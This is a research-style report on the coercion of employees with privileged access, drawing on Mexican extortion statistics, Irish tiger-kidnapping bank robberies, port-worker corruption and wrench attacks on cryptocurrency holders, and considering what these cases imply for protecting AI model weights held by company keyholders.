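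The dark figure is the share of crimes that never reach official records. INEGI counts a crime as hidden if the victim did not report it or prosecutors did not open an investigation. In ENVIPE's 2026 edition, the dark figure for all crimes was 93.4 per cent (Piz, *ENVIPE*, 2026). The survey estimated that 33.8 million crimes occurred in 2025 and that victims reported nine in every 100 (Vanguardia, *Solo uno de cada 100 delitos en México tuvo una resolución positiva*, 2026). The dark figure for extortion was even higher, at an estimated 97 per cent in 2024, according to ENVIPE data cited in unomasuno's *Extorsión* (2026).

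A company should use a survey's own count of crimes where one exists, rather than estimate the total by dividing official records by the share of crimes that reaches them. For Mexico, dividing 12,000 recorded victims by 3 per cent gives 400,000, only about half the number of extortions that INEGI found among businesses alone. The records count victims while the survey counts extortions, and one business can suffer several. INEGI also warns that businesses may mistake a simple written statement for a formal investigation, which would make the dark figure of unrecorded crime look smaller than it is.

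In 58.9 per cent of cases that businesses did not report, they gave reasons that INEGI attributes to the authorities, including slow procedures, distrust and fear of extortion. An employee with the same concerns may not go to the police about a threat, so the company needs to offer another way to get help.

The surveys also give a rough idea of the risk of punishment an attacker faces. In 2025 prosecutors opened an investigation into 8.2 per cent of crimes against businesses, and 4.2 per cent of those investigations brought a suspect before a judge, which is about three in every 1,000 crimes. The final share may be higher because 46.4 per cent of the investigations were still open. The figures also cover all crimes against businesses, including petty theft, and kidnapping an engineer would probably attract far more police attention than the average crime against a shop.

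Whether extortion in Mexico appears to be rising or falling depends on the count. Vanguardia reported 6,702 victims from January to July 2026, fewer than a year earlier. El Imparcial's *Extorsión en México alcanza su nivel más alto en 11 años* (2026) gives 6,562 victims for the first six months, up 9.17 per cent. If both had used the same count, July would have had only 140 victims, compared with an average of almost 1,100 a month from January to June. Vanguardia's total comes from state prosecutors, and El Imparcial's probably covers different cases or uses revised data.

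### Differences between states and businesses

Official records are particularly unreliable for comparing in-person extortion, the kind that matters most here, across Mexican states. Marín, Velasco and colleagues (2026), in *Cobro de piso se combate a ciegas en México*, examined records for January to August 2026. Michoacán classed 95.5 per cent of its extortion cases as in person. Guanajuato had three times as many victims but classed only 4.5 per cent of its cases that way, and Nuevo León had 905 victims but no in-person cases. Real differences between the states can't plausibly explain such a gap, so a company comparing offices in Nuevo León and Michoacán on this measure would mostly be comparing how the two states classify cases.

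Surveys avoid that problem but have others. In 2023 Sonora had the highest share of businesses that suffered any crime, at 37 per cent. Tamaulipas, Oaxaca and Guerrero had the lowest, at about 18 per cent, even though gangs have fought over Tamaulipas and Guerrero for years. Businesses there may suffer fewer crimes, perhaps because one payment to a gang replaces many smaller crimes, or owners may be afraid to talk to an interviewer. The state estimates also have an average margin of error of 15 per cent, so differences between states ranked close together mean little.

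States rank differently when measured by how businesses respond to crime. In 2025, 32.1 per cent of businesses in Tabasco cancelled investments because of crime, compared with 14.5 per cent nationally, but Baja California, Querétaro and Chihuahua had the highest victimisation rates. This may be because a few serious threats affect a business's plans more than many small thefts do.

Medium-sized and large businesses are more likely to be victims of crime than the smallest businesses. In 2023, crime affected 49.0 per cent of medium-sized businesses and 47.3 per cent of large ones, compared with 26.3 per cent of the smallest. In 2025, the figures for medium-sized and large businesses were 51.9 per cent and 48.4 per cent. A company with more staff, telephones and deliveries has more chances to become a victim, so these figures do not show that each of its employees is in more danger. Extortion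 was the most frequent crime among the smallest and small businesses.

Shops and other traders had the highest victimisation rate of any sector in 2025, at 30.5 per cent. In 2023 the rate was 24.2 per cent for services and 21.6 per cent for manufacturing. An AI company would count as a service business, along with restaurants and hairdressers, so the services rate is a poor guide to its own risk. Rates also depend on which businesses are surveyed. In a 2026 survey of 4,021 of its members, Coparmex found that 45.6 per cent had been victims of some crime, far above INEGI's 25.9 per cent. Its members are not a random sample of Mexican businesses, and victims may have been more likely to respond.

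Research on gangs suggests that extortion can be common even where violence is low. In *Market Structure and Extortion* (2021), Brown, Montero and colleagues studied about 50,000 payments that a wholesaler in El Salvador made to gangs. After the gangs agreed in 2016 to stop fighting each other, violence fell sharply but extortion rose by 15 to 20 per cent, because gangs no longer had to compete. Similarly, in Mexico, intentional homicide fell by 38 per cent between two successive 21-month periods while extortion rose by 22 per cent, according to Observatorio Nacional Ciudadano's *Cae la mayoría de los delitos violentos en el sexenio* (2026). A company that judges a city by its murder rate could easily misjudge the risk of extortion there.

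### Comparing kidnapping across countries

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) collects kidnapping figures from governments. Its definition covers detaining someone to get money or force a person to do something, and excludes custody disputes. But governments mostly report what their own laws count as kidnapping, and some include parents who take their children. A safe country with diligent police can therefore have a higher rate than one where gangs regularly kidnap for ransom.

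South African police recorded 17,061 kidnappings in the year to March 2024, about 27 for every 100,000 people. Police breakdowns have linked most such cases to car hijackings and robberies, in which criminals hold the victim while they take a car or empty a bank account. The criminals usually choose these victims for their car or bank card, not because of where they work.

Surveys can give far higher figures than police records. Nigeria's National Bureau of Statistics, in its *Crime Experience and Security Perception Survey* (2024), estimated 2.2 million kidnappings between May 2023 and April 2024, about one for every 100 people. That is 37 times the rate South African police recorded, but it doesn't show that Nigeria is 37 times as dangerous. Kidnapping for ransom is a serious problem in Nigeria, and many families never report it, though a few mistaken answers can also inflate a survey estimate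 of a rare crime. About three-quarters of the estimated kidnappings were in rural areas, where an AI company would be unlikely to put an office.

### What makes a high-extortion jurisdiction

A company can reasonably call a place a high-extortion jurisdiction if criminals who can hurt their victims often extort or kidnap people there and the authorities seldom punish them. A workable test for the first condition is whether each year there is at least one in-person extortion for every 100 businesses, or at least one kidnapping for ransom for every 100,000 residents. A workable test for the second is whether the authorities investigate fewer than one crime in ten. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a company with very valuable weights might set them lower. Companies should apply them to individual cities or states where the data allow, and check the results against an expert rating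 in case fear has kept both the crime records and the survey figures low.

Mexico as a whole meets both conditions. Extortions that did not happen by telephone, 9 per cent of the total, amount to about 1.3 for every 100 businesses, just above the threshold. Demands for protection money, including those by telephone, amount to almost five for every 100. Prosecutors investigate 8.2 per cent of crimes against businesses and, by ENVIPE's estimate, only about 3 per cent of extortions.

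A country with as many telephone extortions as Mexico but almost no protection rackets or kidnapping would have about 13 extortions for every 100 businesses, close to Mexico's 15, yet it would not meet the first condition. That seems right, because many callers there would know little about the people they rang and would have no one nearby to carry out a threat. Staff would mostly need a quick way to check that a relative was safe, and would have less need for guards or secure transport. Some risk would remain, because a caller who had researched one keyholder could frighten that person badly, and an employee might act before checking.

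Recorded kidnapping in Mexico fell by 51 per cent over the same 21-month periods in which extortion rose. A company that judged the country by kidnapping alone might stop classing it as high-risk just as extortion became more common. A company that looked only at the overall extortion rate would wrongly class a country as high-risk if most of the extortion recorded there was nuisance calls.

### From a national rate to 40 keyholders

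Suppose a company has 40 keyholders in South Africa. If each faces the same yearly risk *r*, and the risks are independent, the chance that criminals kidnap at least one in a year is 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴⁰. At the police rate of 27 per 100,000, that is 1.1 per cent, or about one kidnapping every 93 years.

The table adjusts this result one step at a time. Only the first rate is based on published figures. The adjustments use invented values to show how much each one changes the result.

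| Assumption added at each step | Yearly rate per 100,000 | Chance of at least one kidnapping among 40 keyholders |
|---|---|---|
| All kidnappings in police records | 27 | 1.1% |
| Only one in 20 is for ransom | 1.35 | 0.05% |
| Police hear of only one ransom kidnapping in five | 6.75 | 0.3% |
| Criminals are ten times as likely to choose a keyholder as an average resident | 67.5 | 2.7% |
| Company protection prevents three-quarters of these kidnappings | 16.9 | 0.7% |

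The lowest and highest results differ by a factor of about 50, even though every step is plausible. The published rate may be too low for well-paid engineers whose employer is famous and rich. It also leaves out their families. If each keyholder has three close relatives, there are 160 possible hostages instead of 40, and the first result rises from 1.1 to 4.2 per cent. The rate may be too high for people who live in guarded buildings and travel in company cars. The risks are also not independent, because colleagues may share a car or their home addresses may leak together.

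The published rate reflects crimes by people who want money and choose whoever seems profitable, so no multiplier can fully correct it for an attacker who wants the weights. A group that has decided to steal a particular model will look for the people who have access to it, wherever they live. Gangs have kidnapped bank employees' families even in countries with little other kidnapping. The calculation is more useful for deciding how much ordinary protection staff need than for estimating the likelihood that someone will steal the weights.

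### Demands for access

All of these figures mostly count demands for money or goods and seldom count demands for access, which are the cases an AI company most needs data on. ENVIPE's definition of extortion and UNODC's definition of kidnapping both include forcing someone to act, but the headline figures do not separate those cases from demands for payment, so a bank clerk forced to open a vault can be counted in the same total as a family that paid a ransom.

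Coerced employees are especially easy to miss in business surveys. The 2024 business survey's kidnapping category refers to owners, not staff. For most crimes, INEGI's *Módulo de delitos* (2024), the questionnaire for businesses that suffered a crime, asks whether any offender was an employee, but its general questions do not ask whether someone had forced that employee to take part. It skips the questions about offenders for petty theft. If a gang threatened a warehouse worker into taking stock and the employer never learned of the threat, the survey would probably record an ordinary theft.

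## Bank, port and telecom employees forced to misuse their access

Criminals have forced bank employees to open vaults by holding their families hostage, and police in Ireland and Northern Ireland have recorded enough cases to show how well the usual safeguards worked. There is less evidence on port workers and telecom technicians, but a port clerk with a login resembles an AI engineer more in some respects than a bank official with a vault combination does.

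### Tiger kidnapping

The Organised Crime Task Force's *Annual Report and Threat Assessment 2010* defines tiger kidnapping as holding a hostage, or claiming to, in order to force someone else to help steal from an institution or hand over some other ransom. The Task Force brings together police, government departments and businesses in Northern Ireland. Its definition includes bluffs because an employee who cannot reach their family may obey a gang that has no hostage. According to IFSEC Global's *Eye of the tiger*, a security trade article, British gangs had moved from such bluffs towards real kidnappings by 2006.

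Tiger kidnapping is named after the way a tiger stalks its prey. RANE's *Ireland the latest tiger kidnapping trend* (2006) describes attacks that follow long surveillance and usually involve more than one attacker. The surveillance gives the police and the employer a chance to notice the plot before anyone is in danger, and IFSEC Global reports that gangs abandon many attempts at this stage.

Coercers may demand something other than money. In October 1990 the IRA, the Irish republican paramilitary group, took the families of civilian workers hostage and forced the workers to drive car bombs to three British military sites, according to the Sun Journal. Six soldiers and a chef died. The IRA exploited the access these workers had through their jobs, as someone seeking model weights would exploit a keyholder's access.

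### Northern Bank, 2004: two people needed, two families taken

On Sunday 19 December 2004, armed men took over the homes of two officials of the Northern Bank in Belfast. They kept the officials apart, questioned them about the bank's security and told them to go to work as normal the next day, according to The Irish Times' *IRA emerged as chief suspect in £26.5m Northern Bank robbery*. The officials were to get the gang into the main cash vault that Monday night. The gang threatened to kill their families if either official refused or raised an alarm (Associated Press' *$42 Million Bank Robbery in Northern Ireland*).

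The two officials arrived at noon and told no one. At six o'clock one of them carried out a bag holding about £1 million and handed it over. The Independent's *Bank robbers posed as police to fool families* reports that police thought the gang might have been testing whether anyone had alerted them. The gang then emptied the vault, taking £26.5 million in all. Police heard of the robbery only towards midnight (Fox News' *$39 Million Stolen in N. Ireland Bank Heist*). One of the hostages raised the alarm after the gang had left her in remote countryside.

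To stop any employee from opening the vault alone, the bank had two sets of combinations, and no one person knew both. An expert quoted by the Sun Journal thought this was probably why the gang had targeted two officials. He estimated that the gang had more than a dozen members, with at least four guarding each family. The Irish Times reported up to 20 gang members.

Dual control, the banks' version of multi-party authorisation, did not prevent the robbery, but it meant the robbers needed more people. At four guards for each family, robbing a vault that took five people to open would have required 20 guards, plus the people who moved the money. Few criminal groups could assemble such a team and keep it secret, but a state could.

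Requiring more people should also make it more likely that someone raises the alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that each official has an 80 per cent chance of obeying in silence. If they decided independently, two officials would both obey 64 per cent of the time, and five would all obey 33 per cent of the time. But the two officials at the Northern Bank did not decide independently. Each had been told that if he raised the alarm, the other's family would be killed as well as his own, which gave him another reason to stay silent. A company should therefore expect less protection from a second keyholder than this calculation suggests, particularly if the two keyholders know each other well.

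The gang also knew which two people it needed. Schelling's randomly paired watchmen, described earlier, would have been harder to coerce because nobody would have known on Sunday who would be on duty on Monday.

The case also weakens the argument for delay. The officials spent six hours at work among colleagues and telephones, and the police still learned nothing. A longer wait at the vault would have helped only if someone outside the gang's control had known that something was wrong. A waiting period on exports of weights has the same limitation, so a company that relies on one also needs a way to detect threats without depending on the threatened employee.

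Northern Bank could make part of the stolen cash worthless, but an AI developer cannot cancel a stolen copy of its weights. About £13 million of the cash was in new notes, which had known serial numbers and circulated only in Northern Ireland, and The Independent reported that the gang might have to dump them. The bank later replaced its notes with a new design.

Prosecutors later charged one of the two officials with taking part in the robbery, but a court acquitted him in 2008. Employees who remember that case may hesitate to report a threat to their employer for fear of becoming suspects.

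### Bank of Ireland, 2009: one family taken, and colleagues who helped

In February 2009 a gang stole €7.6 million from the Bank of Ireland in Dublin by threatening one employee's family. Synnott (2013) reconstructs the robbery in *Why crime occurs where it does*, a doctoral thesis in psychology. Six armed men took the employee hostage on a Thursday evening, along with his partner, her mother and a five-year-old boy. In the morning the gang moved the other three to another county and sent him to work in his own car to collect cash. He convinced his colleagues that the threat was real, and they helped him get the money. He handed it over at a railway station, then went to the nearest police station, where the police first learned of the crime. The hostages freed themselves about an hour later.

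The bank required staff to raise the alarm as soon as they were separated from the kidnappers, according to the Irish Examiner's *Heist similar to Northern Bank robbery*, and other employees were in the building while he filled the bags. The Independent reported that the authorities were angry because staff had not followed procedures introduced after earlier kidnappings.

For anyone designing an approval rule, the most worrying part is that the colleagues helped even though the gang had not taken their families. They believed that a child and two women might otherwise die, and most decent people would react the same way. A gang can therefore defeat a two-person rule by threatening only one person, if the second learns of the threat and is able to help. An approver who works in another office, and whose duty on hearing of a threat is to call a response team, would be under less pressure than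 a friend at the next desk.

Reporting rules failed in other Irish cases too. A protocol required banks to contact the police before any ransom money left a branch. Nobody followed it in a kidnapping that cost the bank AIB €200,000, according to The Irish Times' *€200,000 stolen as housemate of bank worker held hostage*. In another Bank of Ireland case, more than two hours appear to have passed before executives told the police, and the justice minister said he had "grave concerns" (Irish Examiner's *Ahern 'concerned' over delay in notifying gardaí about tiger raid*).

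These failures probably have a common cause. Calling the police before the money leaves protects the bank and everyone a gang might kidnap next, but the people who have to call are thinking about the current hostages, and most will want to hand over the money to get them home. Training may help, but a rule that requires staff to do something they believe could kill a colleague's child will often fail. A time lock doesn't depend in the same way on staff following a rule under threat.

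Another problem with telling staff to act once they are separated from the gang is that the gang sometimes stays with them. In an earlier kidnapping aimed at National Irish Bank, described in an Irish High Court judgment published by BAILII, the gang told the banker that a man would travel with him to the bank in the morning. The gang also threatened to kneecap his family if anything went wrong.

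After the February robbery, the banks promised senior police officers a review of their security (The Irish Times, *Banks pledge review of security*). Gangs still targeted Bank of Ireland staff at least twice more that year (The Irish Times, *Third kidnapping this year involving B of I staff*). This fits Shortland's concern about quick payments, since gangs across the country now knew that the method had produced millions. But it isn't strong evidence for her view, because a large bank with many branches would be a frequent target anyway.

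### What Synnott found in 51 cases

Synnott's thesis is the fullest study of tiger kidnapping in Ireland. He asked both police forces for every case they had. The Police Service of Northern Ireland gave him 47, covering about five years, and the Garda Síochána, the Republic's police, gave him 23, covering about ten. He discarded 19 because the information was incomplete or he could not tell whether the crime was a tiger kidnapping. That left 36 cases from Northern Ireland and 15 from the Republic.

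Neither force recorded tiger kidnapping as a separate offence. A case might appear as armed robbery, kidnapping, extortion or car theft, and assembling the southern data took about two years. As in Mexico, a company that asks the police how often criminals coerce employees in a given city may get no useful answer, even from a force that investigates such cases well.

Synnott compared distances by road at three stages: from the employee's home to the workplace, from the place of abduction to the place where the gang held the hostage, and from the workplace to the handover. Only the first two differed significantly between north and south. The largest difference was in how far gangs moved the hostages, with a median of zero in the north and 32 kilometres in the south. In at least half of the northern cases, the hostages therefore stayed where the gang had found them, in many cases at home.

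He attributes the difference to the offenders, arguing that former paramilitaries in the north had experience of controlling hostages and felt safe staying in an occupied house, while criminal gangs in the south preferred to get away from it. *Variations in the Journey from Crime* (Synnott, Canter and colleagues, 2016), a journal article based on the same kind of data, repeats this explanation. The explanation is plausible, but the distances are not enough to confirm it. The Organised Crime Task Force also believed that dissident republican groups were involved in tiger kidnappings, but Synnott acknowledges that the reports of paramilitary involvement are largely anecdotal, and he had no information on the backgrounds of the people who committed these 51 crimes. The Republic is also about five times the size of Northern Ireland, which could by itself explain why southern employees lived further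 from work, though it less obviously explains moving a hostage 32 kilometres.

If Synnott is right, people who learned to hold hostages in an armed conflict can still do so for money after it ends. That would be a reason to consider a region's recent conflicts as well as its current crime rate before placing keyholders there.

The study's most important limitation for estimating risk is that it included only cases with an abduction, a hostage, a robbery and a handover of money, in which the employee had obtained the funds. An attempt that the police stopped at the front door, or that ended when an employee called for help, would not qualify. The 51 cases are therefore evidence of how tiger kidnappings proceed once they reach the handover, but not of how often employees refuse or how often an alarm works.

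Some failed tiger kidnappings appear in police reports. In October 2009, police in Northern Ireland arrested three armed men in a field near an intended victim's home, a fourth inside the house and two more the next day. Failed attempts get far less attention than robberies worth millions, so a list of cases compiled from the news makes tiger kidnapping seem to succeed more often than it does.

### Whether bank countermeasures worked

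A few months after the Northern Bank robbery, Alan Skelton of the Northern Ireland police recommended that the cash-handling industry use vetting, confidential reporting, procedures for reporting a kidnap, safes that open only after a delay, remote monitoring, and tracking and dyeing of notes (Skelton 2005, *Major Cash Robberies*). The following year, RANE advised requiring two people to work together to open a safe, though the Northern Bank already had such a rule when it lost £26.5 million.

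No one seems to have published a comparison of branches with and without any of these measures. The available data are yearly counts for Northern Ireland, which provide limited evidence.

| Year | Attacks on cash-in-transit vans | Tiger kidnappings |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 134 | – |
| 2005/06 | – | 7 |
| 2008 | 25 | 12 |
| 2009 | 22 | 16 |
| 2010 | – | 8 |
| 2011 | – | 7 |
| 2013 | 6 | – |

The van figures for 2002 and 2008 come from the Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Organised Crime* (2010). The other figures come from the Organised Crime Task Force's 2010 report and its *Annual Report and Threat Assessment 2006* (2006), *Annual Report 2012* (2012) and *Annual Report & Threat Assessment 2014* (2014). The figures are not fully consistent, as the 2006 report counts 113 armed robberies by organised criminals in 2002/03, fewer than the Audit Office's 134 van robberies in 2002. The periods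 differ, and the definitions probably do too.

Van robberies fell by 81 per cent between 2002 and 2008, which is too large a drop for such differences to explain. A minister told Parliament in January 2004 that attacks had halved in a year (Hansard (2004)). The Audit Office credits close co-operation between police and industry, including a control room run jointly with the cash companies. Other factors, such as the paramilitaries' gradual retreat from crime, may have contributed, but the timing fits the Audit Office's explanation reasonably well.

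Tiger kidnappings rose from seven in 2005/06 to 16 in 2009, while van robberies were falling, and then fell back. Gangs that could no longer rob vans may have turned to employees' families instead. If so, the shift was small, with perhaps nine more kidnappings a year against more than 100 fewer van robberies, though a kidnapping does its victims far more harm. This comparison is rough because it lacks a count of kidnappings for 2002.

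The number of kidnappings is also small enough to change substantially by chance. If the risk had been the same in 2009 and 2010, chance alone would split the kidnappings at least as unevenly as 16 and 8 about 15 per cent of the time. One gang can account for several kidnappings, so a single set of arrests might halve the total. In December 2005, for example, Belfast police arrested four people from what the Task Force called a key armed robbery and tiger kidnap gang. Neither the rise nor the fall is therefore good evidence for or against any particular bank procedure.

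IFSEC Global gives seven reported cases in the United Kingdom as a whole in 2001 and 20 in 2006. It calls this a 100 per cent increase, but the increase is closer to 190 per cent. The article also reports that gangs had begun to target fast-food chains and busy shops as well as banks. Better bank security may have pushed gangs towards these other businesses, or they may have copied a method that worked.

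Holding less cash reduces what a gang can take, but the spread to fast food suggests that it doesn't always deter an attack. When thieves attacked a cash machine in Northern Ireland in 2010, they got nothing because the owner had followed police advice and emptied it. But the AIB kidnappers went to as much trouble for €200,000 as others had for €7.6 million. For an AI company, the nearest equivalent to a cash limit is to keep fewer copies of its best weights in fewer places. An attacker then has fewer keyholders to choose from, but each remaining copy is worth as much as before.

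Policing may have done more than security procedures to reduce tiger kidnappings. By the end of 2011, police had made arrests in three of that year's seven cases and charged seven people. In April 2011 a court sentenced two men to nine and five years for an attempted tiger kidnapping of a bank employee in October 2009. The risk of prosecution was far higher than for crimes against businesses in Mexico. Northern Ireland had about 1.8 million people, so even the 16 cases in 2009 were only 0.9 per 100,000 residents, just under the threshold suggested earlier for a high-extortion jurisdiction. A place below that threshold can still be dangerous for the few people who can open a vault.

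### Port workers: money first, threats later

Traffickers who hide cocaine in shipping containers need someone to get it out of the destination port. Europol, the EU's police agency, studied the problem jointly with the ports of Antwerp, Rotterdam and Hamburg. *Criminal networks in EU ports* (2023) describes how traffickers misuse the reference codes that hauliers present to collect a container. Anyone with the code can collect the container as if they were the real customer. Europol linked the method to at least 200 tonnes of cocaine trafficked through Antwerp and Rotterdam, and noted that it may require only one corrupt insider.

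A clerk who can look up a code alone is a single point of failure, which makes this a worse design than the Northern Bank's vault. The lookup takes moments and looks like ordinary work. Traffickers also ask port staff to tell them where a container is, have it moved, and help the people who come to empty it. IT staff and planners matter as much as dockers because they can see the whole terminal from a screen. In one case that reached the Dutch courts, an employee at an Antwerp terminal connected a storage device carrying malicious software, which let a hacker access the terminal's systems from outside without further help from the employee.

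Richard Staring and colleagues at Erasmus University Rotterdam used interviews and police investigations to study drug crime in the city's port (*Drugscriminaliteit in de Rotterdamse haven*, 2019). In their account, recruiters often approach workers through acquaintances and offer sums that are large compared with the workers' wages. Threats tend to come later, when a worker hesitates or wants to stop. By then the worker has an offence to hide, as in the trap RAND describes.

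The share of these workers who were coerced is hard to estimate, because much of the evidence comes from criminal cases, where defendants have good reason to say they acted out of fear. Recruiters may also offer money and leave the threat unspoken, as in the "silver or lead" (bribe or bullet) model. An employer who sorted such staff into the bribed and the threatened would misclassify many of them, and the same person may belong in a different group a year later.

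Thieves who steal fuel from Pemex, Mexico's state oil company, also pay and threaten employees who know when and where fuel is moving. There appears to be no reliable count of how many employees were threatened, so this case adds little to the evidence from the ports.

A standing threat gives its victim far more time to seek help than a hostage-taking does, but few victims use it. In its 2006 report, the Organised Crime Task Force estimated that victims in Northern Ireland reported fewer than one in ten extortions. About 85 per cent of those who did report declined to help the police investigate, even though every case the police could investigate ended in a conviction. These victims were mostly businesses paying protection money, and employees who have their employer's support might behave differently. Still, it would be unwise to assume that staff under a standing threat will come forward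 just because they have months to do so.

### Abducted technicians in Mexico

Some Mexican gangs seem to have abducted employees for their technical skills. In June 2009, armed men abducted nine technicians from the telephone company Nextel in Nuevo Laredo, on the US border. The Mexican news site Animal Político reported in 2012 that at least 36 engineers and technicians had disappeared over about four years, including employees of IBM and of a large construction group. The usual explanation is that the Zetas, then the dominant gang in the region, needed people to build and run a private radio network, parts of which the Mexican military later found and dismantled.

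The evidence for this is circumstantial, resting mainly on the victims' occupations, the existence of the network and the lack of ransom demands. The count comes from journalists. Thousands of people with no technical skills disappeared in northern Mexico in the same years, so some technicians would have disappeared too even if no gang had been looking for them. It is harder to explain all nine disappearances that way.

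The gangs apparently wanted these technicians for their labour and not for access to an employer's systems, so they were not coerced insiders in the sense used here. If an engineer with access to model weights is kidnapped, the company can protect the weights by quickly noticing the absence and suspending the engineer's login, but it cannot stop the kidnappers from using what the engineer knows. An attacker who had stolen a model but could not run it or train it further might want that knowledge, although this becomes less likely as more people, and AI models themselves, can do the work.

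### Which features carry over to model weights

The cases differ on five points that determine which defences can work. The last row of the table is an inference about AI companies and does not describe any known case.

| Case | Hostage or standing threat | One act or repeated service | Inside information the attacker needed | Time available | Could the employee raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
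| Northern Bank, 2004 | Two families held | One night | Who held the combinations, how the bank was guarded | About a day | Yes, for six hours at work, but neither did |
| Bank of Ireland, 2009 | One family held | One morning | Who could reach the cash | Overnight | Yes, and colleagues knew, but police heard only after the handover |
| Port staff | Mostly standing threat, often after a bribe | Often repeated | Which employees could see or move containers | Weeks to years | Yes, but often at the cost of admitting an earlier offence |
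| Technicians in Mexico | The employee was taken | Probably continuing work | Little beyond the person's trade | Indefinite | Probably not |
| Keyholder at an AI company | Either | One act if controls are weak, several if they are strong | Who can approve or carry out an export | Hours to months | Depends on the company |

The most important factor is whether one act is enough to move the weights, because this affects everything else. A gang can hold a family overnight, but three weeks is far more difficult because relatives, schools and neighbours will ask questions. If moving the weights takes a single command and a few hours, a keyholder is in much the same position as the Bank of Ireland employee. If it takes several steps over several weeks, the attacker will probably have to let the family go and rely on a standing threat, as traffickers do in ports. The keyholder then has many chances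 to ask for help privately, provided they trust the company to respond discreetly.

The Northern Bank gang had to know who held the combinations, and an attacker who wants model weights likewise has to know who can approve an export. That is harder to learn from outside than who manages a bank, but former staff, contractors and online profiles can reveal a good deal. Cryptocurrency holders, the subject of the next section, find it even harder to hide their role.

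Physical bulk protects model weights less than it protects cash. The Northern Bank gang needed a van to take away £26.5 million in notes, and anyone watching the street might have seen it, whereas weights can be taken over a network or on storage devices. An automated limit on outgoing data is more like a time lock than a reporting rule, because it doesn't depend on an employee's courage.

The cases also differ in how easy they are to discover afterwards. A bank notices an empty vault by the next morning, which is one reason police counts of tiger kidnapping are fairly good. A port clerk who passes on a code takes nothing the terminal will miss, since the drugs belonged to the traffickers. Copying model weights likewise leaves the originals in place. The published record probably exaggerates how often hostage-takers succeed, because failed and abandoned attempts get little attention. With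 quiet, repeated coercion, it may understate the success rate, because the most successful cases have not been found.

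## Violence against people who hold cryptocurrency keys

No bank can stop or reverse a bitcoin payment. The owner controls the coins with a private key, a secret number that authorises transfers, and anyone else who gets the key can move the coins within minutes. Olejnik explains in *Physical attacks on crypto holders* that a thief therefore only has to force the victim to make a transfer, without breaking into the system. Among ordinary crimes, this is the closest parallel to coercing a keyholder at an AI company, because in both cases a very valuable digital asset can depend on what one threatened person does.

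People in the industry call such a crime a "wrench attack". The name comes from an XKCD web comic in which two characters discuss getting past strong encryption by threatening the data's owner with a $5 wrench.

### The first systematic study

Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Wrench Attacks*, define a wrench attack as physically targeting cryptocurrency owners to take their coins by force or by threatening force or harm. They interviewed ten people, six of whom were victims or directly associated with victims, and learned of 11 attacks. They also searched roughly 110 million posts on 36 underground forums and found no reports of attacks. On Bitcointalk, a forum for cryptocurrency users, they found 672 posts on the subject, but only three were victims' accounts.

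Most of their evidence comes from 146 news articles covering December 2014 to October 2023. Nearly all the articles were on a list kept by Jameson Lopp, co-founder of Casa, a company that helps people store bitcoin. They counted 105 attacks that met their definition. In *Bitcoin 2025 Wrench Attacks*, Lopp (2025) compares the 672 forum posts with his list and concludes that the list misses most attacks. He may be right, but the posts don't show this, because nearly all of them discussed the subject without reporting an attack.

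The attackers got the coins, or access to them, in 70 of the 105 cases and failed in 29. The outcome of the other six is unclear. Burglary was the most common main offence, with 38 cases, followed by kidnapping with 24 and robbery with 23. Murder was the main offence in six cases. About a quarter of the attacks happened when people met to trade coins in person, which has no real counterpart at an AI company.

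In 27 cases the victim was a professional or public figure in cryptocurrency. Ordekian and colleagues warn that owning few coins does not protect people known to work in the field, because attackers assume they own more. *$5 Wrench Attacks* (2025), a Bentham's Gaze summary of the research, gives the example of an engineer at a cryptocurrency company. An attacker could likewise wrongly assume that an AI engineer has access to weights.

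Victims told the police about only two of the 11 attacks described in the interviews. Some feared that publicity would attract more attackers, and others doubted that the police would take them seriously. The interviews included six incidents of blackmail or verbal abuse, compared with three in the much larger set of news reports. Someone the victim knew was involved in five of the 11 interview incidents, but in only 11 of the 105 in the news. Ten interviews are too few to give reliable proportions, but the difference suggests that lists compiled from the news miss many quiet threats from acquaintances. A standing threat against an employee might look much like those.

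The study's definition excludes insider threats, where the target is not an individual's own cryptocurrency. It might therefore exclude a case in which a gang forced an exchange employee to release customers' coins. In three of the 105 attacks, offenders broke into cryptocurrency businesses and assaulted staff, but three cases are too few to show how employees respond.

### Counts for 2025 and 2026

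Several organisations now count these attacks. The table combines figures from the security company CertiK (*2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* and a later count, CertiK 2026) and from The Block (*A record year for wrench attacks*, 2025, and *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026*, 2026). Chainalysis and TRM Labs are companies that trace cryptocurrency payments.

| Who counted | Area | First half of 2025 | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
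|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertiK | World | 39 | 72 | 52 |
| Lopp | World | – | About 70 | – |
| TRM Labs | World | – | About 60 | – |
| CertiK | France | 10 | 19 | 33 |
| Chainalysis | France | – | 19 | 30 |
| French interior minister | France | 45 | – | 77 |

CertiK counts only attacks with public evidence, such as a police statement, a court document, reliable press coverage or the victim's own account. Lopp requires press coverage or a court case and relies on English-language news alerts, so he may miss attacks elsewhere. The similar totals for 2025 only weakly confirm one another, because all the compilers probably depend on many of the same news stories. CertiK first counted 37 attacks in the first half of 2025 and later raised the figure to 39, so its 2026 figure may rise too.

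The French figures suggest that much of the recent increase in CertiK's count comes from CertiK finding a larger share of attacks. Between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, the minister's count of French attacks rose by 71 per cent, while CertiK's more than tripled, from 22 to 43 per cent of the minister's. At the earlier ratio, CertiK would have counted about 17 French attacks in 2026 instead of 33, and its world total would have fallen slightly, to 36. This is only a rough check, because the minister may use a broader definition. But outside France, CertiK's count fell from 29 to 19.

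Dollar totals are even less reliable. Chainalysis estimates that attackers stole $58 million in 2025 and more than $30 million in the first half of 2026. Including unpaid ransom demands, blocked transfers and recovered funds raises its totals to $180 million and $107 million. CertiK also combines thefts with demands, but its totals are $41 million for 2025 and $124 million for the first half of 2026. A few cases can dominate such totals, as one British victim lost about $24 million.

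Chainalysis also found that victims paid in 67 per cent of attempts in 2024, 49 per cent in 2025 and 26 per cent in 2026 up to late June. The company attributes the fall to a wave of less carefully targeted attacks in France, not to better defences. If so, the earlier, higher rates are a better guide to attacks on people who hold keys to model weights, because those attackers would have to choose their victims carefully.

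### The French attacks

In January 2025 a gang abducted David Balland and his wife from their home in Méreau, France. Balland co-founded Ledger, a French company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. The gang demanded €10 million, cut off one of his fingers and sent video evidence to his business associates. Police freed him after a 48-hour search involving 230 officers of an elite unit, and found his wife tied up in the boot of a car. The gang made its demand to people it had not captured. A gang could similarly hold one engineer and order a colleague to release model weights.

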